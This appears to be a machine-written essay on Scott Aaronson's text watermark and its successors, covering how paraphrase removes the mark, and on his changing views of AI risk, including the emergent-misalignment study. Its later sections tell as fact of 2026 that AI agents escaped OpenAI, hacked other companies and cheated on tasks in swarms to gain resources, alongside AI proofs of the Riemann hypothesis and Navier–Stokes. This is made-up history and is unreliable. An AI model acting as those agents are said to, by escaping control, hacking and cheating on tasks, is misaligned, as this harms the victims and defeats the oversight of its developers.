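In ordinary text r has nothing to do with the choice of words, and the score −ln(1 − r) averages 1 per token. In watermarked text the chosen tokens tend to have a high r. If the model was choosing among n equally likely tokens, the chosen token is the one with the largest r, and its average score is the harmonic number H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Harmonic numbers are also defined for fractions, and a watermarked token of probability p scores H(1/p) on average. A token that was certain to appear (p = 1) averages 1, the same as ordinary text, so it carries no signal. A token of probability 1/2 averages 1.5, and one of probability 1/10 averages about 2.9.

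A passage of 100 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options, has an expected score of 150 if it is watermarked and 100 if it is not. The standard deviation for ordinary text is 10, so 150 is five standard deviations above its average. The chance of an ordinary passage scoring that high is about 6 in a million. A bell curve would give about 3 in 10 million, but the score follows a gamma distribution, which has a longer tail. About half of watermarked passages would score below 150. If the detector flagged everything above 125, it would wrongly flag about 1 per cent of ordinary passages and catch about 99 per cent of watermarked ones.

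Real text contains many tokens that are nearly certain. Suppose the same 100 choices are scattered through a passage of 400 tokens, and the other 300 tokens are forced. The expected score is now 450 for watermarked text and 400 for ordinary text, but the standard deviation has doubled to 20, so ordinary text would reach 450 about 8 times in a thousand. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives a general rule that the expected score of a watermarked text of T tokens is at least T + 0.64H, where H is the text's total entropy, a measure of how much real choice the model had (in units based on natural logarithms). The paper's detector uses a second, smaller model to estimate the entropy at each token and gives more weight to tokens where the model had more choice.

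### What weakens the signal

The watermark needs entropy, and there is almost none after "2 + 2 =". Proofs, lists of facts and quotations raise the same difficulty. Code is disputed. Aaronson thought most code had plenty of entropy, because a programmer can name variables freely and write a+b or b+a. The commenter who raised the question replied that models copy the conventions of the code around them and that automatic formatters remove any choice about spacing. Anthropic expects a weaker watermark in code than in most other writing, which supports the commenter's view.

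Short passages are also hard to judge. In 2022 Aaronson said that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough, and OpenAI's figures for textGrain, the text watermark it announced in October 2026, are similar. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, with a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

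The figure in Rijo's headline concerns editing. Changing one word spoils more than one score, because each token's r also depends on the tokens before it. In a version of Aaronson's scheme that looks back four tokens, random changes to a quarter of the tokens would leave only about 24 per cent of the scores intact (0.75⁵). Looking back fewer tokens makes the watermark more resistant to editing, but the same short run of tokens then recurs more often and forces the same choice each time. A few scattered edits to a long text do little harm to the watermark, but a thorough paraphrase or a translation by another program removes it.

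With a fixed key, Aaronson's original rule also produces the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so a user who presses "regenerate" gets nothing new, and the model can get stuck in a loop if a phrase repeats. Sander and colleagues restore some variety by switching at random between two keys as the model writes.

### Successors, and a limit in principle

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which its researchers described in *Nature* in 2024, solves the repetition problem differently. The software draws candidate tokens at random from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, using keyed functions to decide each match. Because the candidates are random, the same prompt can lead to different answers, but the winning tokens still tend to score high under the key.

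Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) came with a detector that anyone could run in a browser. Users could edit samples of watermarked text and see whether the watermark survived. A public detector was easy to offer for a demonstration because the key wasn't being used to check students' essays.

Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir strengthened Aaronson's guarantee. His proof covers one token at a time, so someone without the key who repeated a prompt many times could notice that the same few words always led to the same next word. In their version, the software writes the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness until it contains enough entropy, then feeds that opening into the pseudorandom function for the rest. Different answers have different openings, so repeating a prompt doesn't expose the watermark. They proved that, under standard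 cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked output from unmarked output, however many prompts they try. However, detection requires a long enough stretch of text to survive unedited.

Their theorem shows that a watermark can be impossible to notice, but Boaz Barak and colleagues argued that no watermark can be impossible to remove. They assume an attacker who can tell a good answer from a bad one and can make small random changes that usually keep it good. After enough changes, the text is in effect a random choice from all the good answers, and no trace of the key remains. Two commenters on Aaronson's post doubted the assumptions, since small changes may never lead from one good essay to a very different one without passing through bad ones. One of them also pointed out that the impossibility theorem seems to allow the attacker an astronomically long time.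 These doubts matter less for schemes like Aaronson's, which ordinary paraphrase already defeats, than for what he calls "semantic watermarking", which marks the underlying concepts instead of the tokens. He wrote that semantic watermarking now seems to work, though without theoretical guarantees.

After four years, Aaronson's selection rule still does well in comparisons. Sander and colleagues cite a large 2025 study by Fernandez and colleagues, which found that it offered by far the best combination of text quality and detectability, ahead of SynthID-Text and the other methods tested. TextSeal, which Fernandez also worked on, builds on the rule and detected its mark more reliably than SynthID-Text did when Meta adjusted both to give equally varied answers. On 2 December 2026, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* introduced another descendant of the rule, which picks one of several hidden sets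 of keys for each request. Its detector identified 91 to 95 per cent of 256-token outputs with a target of one false alarm in a thousand, ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and a newer TextSeal. Mistral also checked the proofs behind the method by computer.

Each of these companies tested its own product against its rivals' and ranked its own first. OpenAI had also reported, without publishing figures, that textGrain matched or beat everything it tried, including SynthID-Text. The leading schemes from Meta and Mistral both still pick tokens by Aaronson's rule. The rule is now an option in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. A commenter at Claremont Graduate University planned to use it to confirm that students' work did come from the university's own model.

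### OpenAI builds it and holds it back

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a researcher at OpenAI, implemented and tested the scheme, and in November 2022 Aaronson told his Austin audience that a prototype was working. He hoped OpenAI would include it in future versions of GPT. According to Aaronson, the company's leaders decided against it mainly because they feared customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor that did not watermark its text.

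In an August 2024 article on the dispute, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had the tool ready for about a year, and that internal documents rated it 99.9 per cent effective when a passage contained enough new text. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI's public explanation was instead that people could get round the mark by rewording text with another model, and that a detector might stigmatise non-native English speakers who rely on AI to help them write.

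Both stated reasons are real drawbacks, but both still applied when OpenAI adopted a watermark two years later. The survey fits Aaronson's account better. If only one company marks its text, it may lose customers, but if every company has to, those customers have nowhere else to go. He had hoped that California would require this, but the state's law covered only images, video and audio.

Aaronson described the scheme in many talks, including one at Anthropic, but never published a paper on it. He recalled that by the time he sat down to write one, other researchers seemed to have absorbed the idea and moved on.

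### Google, the EU and Claude

Google began to watermark Gemini's text in 2024. Accounts differ on who can check for the watermark. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, wrote in *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good* (August 2026) that Google has a public detector. Aaronson wrote that Google heavily restricts access, which made the watermark of little use to the academics who kept begging him for a way to catch cheating. He mostly sends them to Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for the habits of AI prose. A commenter complained that Pangram had attributed whole stretches of his wife's children's book to AI. The calculation above gives a watermark's chance of a false alarm from the mathematics alone, but there is no equivalent calculation for a style detector.

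The EU then imposed the kind of requirement Aaronson had wanted from California. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated content identifiable by machine. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for new models, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gave 2 December as the deadline for older ones. In May, a study for the European Commission (2026) had evaluated text-marking methods on whether they work, survive editing, resist forgery, are easy for outsiders to check, and allow a common detector for all companies. It found existing techniques "promising". By July, Anthropic and about 190 other signatories had agreed to a code of practice for carrying out the law.

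Anthropic first announced its watermark on 11 August, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*. Three days later, Anthropic explained that it was using a version of SynthID-Text, from a family of methods that "go back to a proposal by Scott Aaronson in 2022". Anthropic said it would mark text worldwide, because it had no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe, and would add older models over the following months. The watermark does not identify users. Aaronson wrote "Thanks, EU!" and said he was gratified by the credit and surprised that watermarking was happening at all.

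Anthropic also promised a detection service "soon". Stellman (2026) wrote on 20 November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test a text.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with a narrower plan. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. According to Rijo, OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT and Codex text by default only in the EU. Customers elsewhere who build on its models can switch the mark on. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, because OpenAI worries about missed marks and false alarms. Anyone can check images and audio with its public verification tool. OpenAI also plans to release the textGrain method as open source. Others could then run it with their own keys, but a teacher could not use the release to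 check whether ChatGPT wrote an essay.

### Does the mark make the writing worse?

Anthropic's announcement provoked far more anger than Google had in two years of doing much the same thing. The best-known complaint was *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Gruber, 2026), by John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, a widely read blog about Apple. He wants a model to choose the very best word every time. Since no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, he argued, hiding a signal in the choice of words must lower the quality somewhat.

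Gruber was describing the "red and green list" method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. He had taken the idea from declaude's *How AI text watermarking works*, an interactive essay that mainly demonstrates that method. At each step, a key sorts the candidates into two lists, and the software makes the green ones more likely. This changes the model's probabilities, and his objection to it is reasonable, but Anthropic's method leaves the probabilities unchanged.

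Aaronson called Gruber an ignoramus on the subject and replied that "the original document" had only been a set of probabilities until the software picked from it. Mowshowitz was kinder about Gruber's intuition, agreeing that if a model always gave the same answer, any hidden mark would make it at least slightly worse. He said people go wrong because they don't realise that the output is already random. One of Aaronson's commenters added that software can always pick the most likely word, but developers usually avoid this because it tends to produce worse prose. In a follow-up, Gruber allowed that a watermark could leave the quality of the text unharmed but thought this highly unlikely, and asked for examples.

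Google compared users' ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without, and found no significant difference. Sander and colleagues had people compare 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages and found no difference that they could perceive. A thumbs-up is a crude measure of whether a word was the right one, so the proof is the better answer to Gruber. The tests mainly confirm that the software does what the proof assumes. But the proof averages over keys and covers only single tokens. With one fixed key, a user may see less variety across many answers, so much of the design of the newer schemes is meant to restore that variety.

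Gruber also argued that nothing except his own needs should influence text that a tool writes for him, an objection of principle that mathematics cannot settle. Mowshowitz replied that every AI model results from thousands of decisions its makers took for other reasons, including legal ones, and that people object only to the decisions they notice.

Both defenders concede that a determined person can remove the mark, which Aaronson calls the central technical drawback. Mowshowitz mainly worries that the worst offenders will remove it and then cite the clean result as proof of innocence. He expects few people to bother, since anyone can already rewrite a text until it passes Pangram and hardly anyone does. He also accepts that the watermark shows only that an AI processed the words, so text written by a person can test positive after an AI translates it. Anthropic says that its detector will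 not be able to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

Another commenter, Alex Selby, thought the EU was asking for something no watermark could provide. Learning whether any AI wrote a text would require testing it against every company's key, and text from models that people run and modify on their own computers may have no mark. Each extra test also adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent detectors that each wrongly flag 1 per cent of human writing, an essay a student wrote without AI would have about an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one.

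## Why he was not terrified in 2023, and what changed by 2026

OpenAI had not yet decided what to do with the watermark when Aaronson visited the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2023. His friends there, many of whom shared Yudkowsky's fears, kept asking why AI didn't frighten him more. He would reply that he spent his days on tools to make it safer, and ask whether they wanted him to stop. They told him to carry on, but wondered why he didn't "seem more sad and defeated" as he did it. He answered them that March in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*

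### The bullying analogy

Aaronson restated the fear of AI in words a medieval peasant would understand: an alien will soon be far smarter than we are, it may be plotting to kill us, and its friendliness so far proves nothing, so we must shackle or destroy it first. This sounded to him like the bullies who had tormented him at school, the administrators who held back gifted children, Pol Pot, and antisemites throughout history. He had dropped out of high school and started college at 15, and when he began to meet people smarter than himself, he decided to befriend and learn from them. Now his friends wanted him to fear a mind "solely because it's alien and because it's so smart", before it had harmed anyone.

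He admitted that the cases differ, and wrote that Yudkowsky could easily list at least 30 disanalogies. He spelled out one of them: the gap between a school bully and Évariste Galois, a nineteenth-century mathematical prodigy, is tiny compared with the gap between Galois and a superintelligence, and nothing in history prepares us for a difference that large. He called this an emotional answer to an emotional question.

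Bullying is wrong largely because the victim threatens nobody, so the analogy assumes that a superintelligence would threaten nobody either, which is the point in dispute. It also makes humans the stronger party, whereas Yudkowsky fears we would be the weaker one. Aaronson soon made the opposite comparison himself. In the comments under *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that May, he told a sceptic that there are examples of a more intelligent species displacing less intelligent ones, "namely us".

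### Does intelligence improve goals?

His other argument was about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The standard example is a mind far beyond Einstein's that wants only to make paperclips, and kills everyone for the iron in their blood. If the thesis is true, superintelligence does not guarantee kindness.

Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so moving along one takes you no distance along the other. Aaronson rejected the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version" and said he believed at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". On this view, a mind that becomes more intelligent also moves towards better goals, though perhaps not very far. He agreed that some people with an IQ of 180 care mostly about heroin, but thought it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much.

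Aaronson argues that orthogonality does not hold in practice, because education improves people morally. If orthogonality did hold, he says, education would only make people better at getting what they already wanted, and we should prefer anyone who doesn't share our values to stay ignorant.

The first premise generalizes too quickly from humans to all minds. Human learners start with an evolved capacity for empathy and desire for other people's approval. Learning how slaves suffer can change what a slaveholder wants if he already cares a little about suffering. Education may therefore improve people and still do nothing for a mind that lacks those drives. A commenter, JimV, made a similar point under the post, writing that evolution gave us our drives but engineers will give an AI its own. Aaronson replied that this was "very well-said" but did not explain why his premise still held. He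 might have answered that language models learn from human writing and could pick up human concerns along with human knowledge, but that claim concerns one way of building AI and needs its own evidence.

Aaronson relied on history for the second premise. He credited education with widening our circles of empathy and helping to end slavery, and he described the Second World War as a "civilization-scale test" of orthogonality. He argued that the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful people, including Fermi, Turing and von Neumann. He considered the professors who became Nazis mostly resentful mediocrities. He allowed Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions, but said that Martin Heidegger was exactly the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi.

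This is a selective reading of the war. If brilliant Nazis are exceptions and obscure philosophers are the wrong kind of clever, very little evidence could count against the claim. A reader called AG later pointed out that German universities were among the best in the world until the Nazis took over. Many of the scientists on Aaronson's list had fled because they or their families were Jewish, which shows that persecution wastes talent but not that talented people prefer justice. The winning side also included Stalin. Still, education plausibly has a weak tendency to make people more decent, which is all the Pretty Large Angle Thesis needs.

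However, a weak tendency gives little protection. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and Aaronson agreed with that. He found it strange that such an AI would master moral philosophy in order to deceive us and never use it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he wrote. "I deny that it's trivial." People on Yudkowsky's side usually reply that the AI would understand every argument for changing its goal but ignore them all, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. The practical disagreement is about how easily developers could build such a mind by accident, and the history of education provides little evidence about that.

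Aaronson's better argument came from the systems he was working with. He said one could describe ChatGPT's goal as being friendly and helpful, predicting the next token, both, or neither. Future AIs might likewise have goals that are partial, malleable, or dependent on how one describes the system. He was "just enough of a moral realist" (someone who thinks there are moral truths to discover) to believe that if one of those goals was the pursuit of wisdom, it would rule out killing people for their iron. Boaz Barak agreed in the comments that there was no reason to expect a superintelligence to pursue a single goal obsessively. He added that modern AI does nothing perfectly, but an AI that hid its intentions would have to behave perfectly until it struck.

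These points count against the picture of a machine with "maximise paperclips" written into its code. They are less reassuring about danger in general, because an AI with several goals can do harm pursuing any of them. If a model's goals are malleable, training can also make them worse.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues showed how little training that might take. They took OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers named this effect "emergent misalignment". A model trained on insecure code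 that the user had requested for a computer security class did not turn malicious, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have made the difference.

Aaronson discussed the result the following month in a post called *The Evil Vector*. He considered it the most surprising and important discovery that alignment researchers had yet made. He thought the training had pushed the whole model along a single internal direction that runs from good to evil. This would make both evil and good AIs easier to build than people had thought. Even Yudkowsky thought the result was possibly the best AI news of the year so far.

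The experiment supports part of what Aaronson believed in 2023. A model's values seem to be linked, so one bad habit can bring others with it, and perhaps one good habit can too. But the orthogonality thesis is about whether *intelligence* brings good values, and on that question the experiment is evidence against his view. GPT-4o had been trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, yet training it on 6,000 pieces of bad code still changed its character. Aaronson had expected that separating knowledge from goals would take some effort. Here it took very little, and the researchers had not been trying to make the model malicious in general.

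### What the 2 per cent meant

Aaronson became known for a "p(doom)" of 2 per cent, p(doom) being a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. The number came from the post before *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, in which he introduced his "Faust parameter", the risk of existential catastrophe that he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said that it might be as high as 0.02. This was a limit on the risk he would accept, not an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was. Some readers took it as a forecast, and Mowshowitz asked him why his probability was "merely" 2 per cent.

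Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity" at about 2 per cent. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind in the coming century far higher, because of nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. He thought AI had certainly not lowered that risk, and he expected it to be involved in any such catastrophe because it would be involved in everything. But he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity as in destroying it, so he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

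On these figures, Aaronson's estimate of the risk was already about the highest he was willing to accept. Similar chances of rescue and ruin also don't justify going ahead at once, since a slower approach might keep most of the chance of rescue and reduce the risk of ruin.

In December 2023, replying to people whose own p(doom) was far higher, Aaronson explained that he had reached it by "a rigorous Bayesian methodology". He had taken the geometric mean of the 50 per cent that his rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1 per cent that his other friends might, so that both camps would sneer at him equally. The joke is arithmetically sound:

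√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

He also said the 2 per cent had covered only the classic scenario of an AI like the paperclip maximiser. This is narrower than what he had written in March, since a race to build AI could also play a central part in extinction by provoking a war. He had a "much higher probability" for a catastrophe involving AI in some way, but he gave no number. Giving one would have required deciding what counts as a critical role, and he observed that people still can't agree whether Facebook played one in Donald Trump's election in 2016.

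A single probability also doesn't show what a person expects if humanity survives. *Five Worlds of AI*, which Aaronson wrote with Barak in April 2023, describes five possible futures. In "AI-Fizzle", progress soon stalls. If progress continues, civilisation may remain recognisable, either as "Futurama", where AI is a powerful tool that makes life better for most people, or as "AI-Dystopia", where governments and companies use the same tool for surveillance and control. Or it may change beyond recognition, into "Singularia", where superintelligent AIs look after us like benevolent gods, or "Paperclipalypse", where they wipe us out. Two people could each give Paperclipalypse 2 per cent but want very different laws, because one expects Futurama and the other AI-Dystopia.

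### Moving towards Yudkowsky, 2025

Aaronson never saw himself as an opponent of people who worried about AI. When a podcaster titled an interview with him "Against AI Doomerism" in 2023, Aaronson said his views were "a bit more complicated" than that. He told a reader that Yudkowsky might be overconfident and arrogant, with "clear messianic tendencies", and still deserve "eternal credit" for seeing the importance of alignment decades before most people.

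In May 2025 he read a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case for a mass audience. In a post named after the book, Aaronson wrote that AI systems had already begun to lie to people to achieve a goal and to hack their own tests, as Yudkowsky had warned, and that AI companies were racing each other and abandoning their safety commitments. He was still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, and still suspected that their nanotechnology scenario overlooked practical bottlenecks. But he thought that a reader who accepted only a quarter of the book would finish it convinced that governments needed to be more cautious, and he wanted citizens to press for that caution.

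Aaronson had also softened on orthogonality. In 2023 he had rejected the practical version of the thesis, but now he wrote that he didn't *know* whether an AI's goals were orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that mattered. He was about to debate the question with Soares at LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers in Berkeley. The day before, a commenter argued that the thesis must be wrong because curing disease and making paperclips both require factories and scientific research. Aaronson replied that this was "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek the same resources, which is another part of the case for doom. Orthogonality, he explained, was about whether, for instance, having a PhD makes a person less likely to become a Nazi. He remained sceptical of strong forms of the thesis but did not think the answer was obvious. He and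 Soares stayed on good terms, and in February 2026 Aaronson announced that he would host Soares at his university for a talk about the book.

Another commenter asked him about "AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Aaronson found its timescale "aggressive", especially towards the end, but he could not rule out that within two years self-replicating AI agents would be loose on the internet, perhaps taking control of infrastructure and weapons. He still defended having asked Yudkowsky's followers in 2008 what exactly they wanted him to do, since nobody could say then. By 2025 they could, and their requests for regulation, transparency and more alignment research were quite ordinary.

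That September, Aaronson used GPT-5 in his own research with Freek Witteveen on the limits of quantum proof systems. They needed to show that the largest eigenvalue of a changing matrix could not stay extremely close to 1 for long. GPT-5's first answer was wrong. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Aaronson described explaining the mistake to the model, which "apologized, and tried again", much as a graduate student would. After several rounds, it suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. This sum shoots up when any eigenvalue approaches 1 and is simple enough to control, so it gave them their proof. Aaronson thought at the time that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper of that kind, but could help a researcher who was stuck.

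### "The wild prophecies have come true"

A year later that judgement was badly out of date. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, on 15 September 2026, Aaronson recalled that in 2006 even his most sceptical colleagues would have said superintelligence would not appear from somebody's basement without warning. They would have expected signs first, such as AI agents escaping their makers' control and conspiring to hack websites, and AIs solving famous mathematical problems, and would have said that was the time to panic. Aaronson wrote that he still held this sceptical view, and that both signs had now appeared.

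*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) gives a chronology of the first sign. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet, where they started hacking other companies in July. Swarms of them worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The second sign came on 8 September, when OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

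Unlike a proof, which shows what an AI can do, an escape is some evidence of what it will do without being asked. Aaronson had told Filan that the first AI to deceive people for its own purposes would change the whole discussion, and the escapes came close to that. They also bear on the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, because if greater intelligence brings better goals, the effect was too weak to keep some of the most capable agents yet built from breaking into other people's computers.

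Aaronson then wrote that Yudkowsky "was *right*" about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in our lifetimes, and that "you and I were *wrong*". He compared his change of mind to accepting Jesus only after the Second Coming, which he called "the epistemic bare minimum". He withdrew his old judgement of which problem would matter most. He said that there was still enormous uncertainty, but that the rest of our lives would mostly revolve around AI and how well people direct its power "toward human flourishing". He did not say that AI would probably kill everyone, retract his doubts about orthogonality, or give a new number to replace the 2 per cent. He also did not need to give up his belief in gradual change, since the warnings had come before any catastrophe.

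Within weeks, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day, which he described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Among them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son told her she had got "cooked". She thought the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

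In November, Physical Superintelligence, a startup, used an internal Claude model to prove one of Aaronson's own conjectures. He and Andris Ambainis had made it in 2009, about polynomials in variables that are each 0 or 1. Suppose such a polynomial has degree d, always takes a value between 0 and 1, and varies appreciably from one input to another. They conjectured that some single variable must then have an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d. The proof shows that the influence is at least about 1/d⁶. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* explains why this matters for quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm looks up bits of its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, then the next, until the polynomial is almost constant and the answer is clear.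 A quantum computer therefore has no enormous advantage in the number of look-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson was satisfied to have been right and disappointed that humans had not proved it first.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Aaronson had once suggested that problem to Filan as a possible alarm bell. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, he reported telling his wife, who was worried about a leak in their house, that many of the smartest people he knew expected "the end of the entire known world" in 12 to 18 months. She said they should still fix the leak. Aaronson did not say that he shared the forecast.

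Four days later, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, he discussed Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. He raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent. He did not estimate the probability of human survival, and wrote only that he would pray for a world "that my children and I will be glad to inhabit" at the bottom of "this terrifying rollercoaster".

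On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson wrote that the past week had felt very much as he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity would. He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for the part of the world that involves hard mathematical problems. But he expected some of the new algorithms to break codes in current use, and was virtually certain that the AI companies already had one or more undisclosed discoveries of that kind. He was much less sure what they had found, and did not want to spread unverified rumours.
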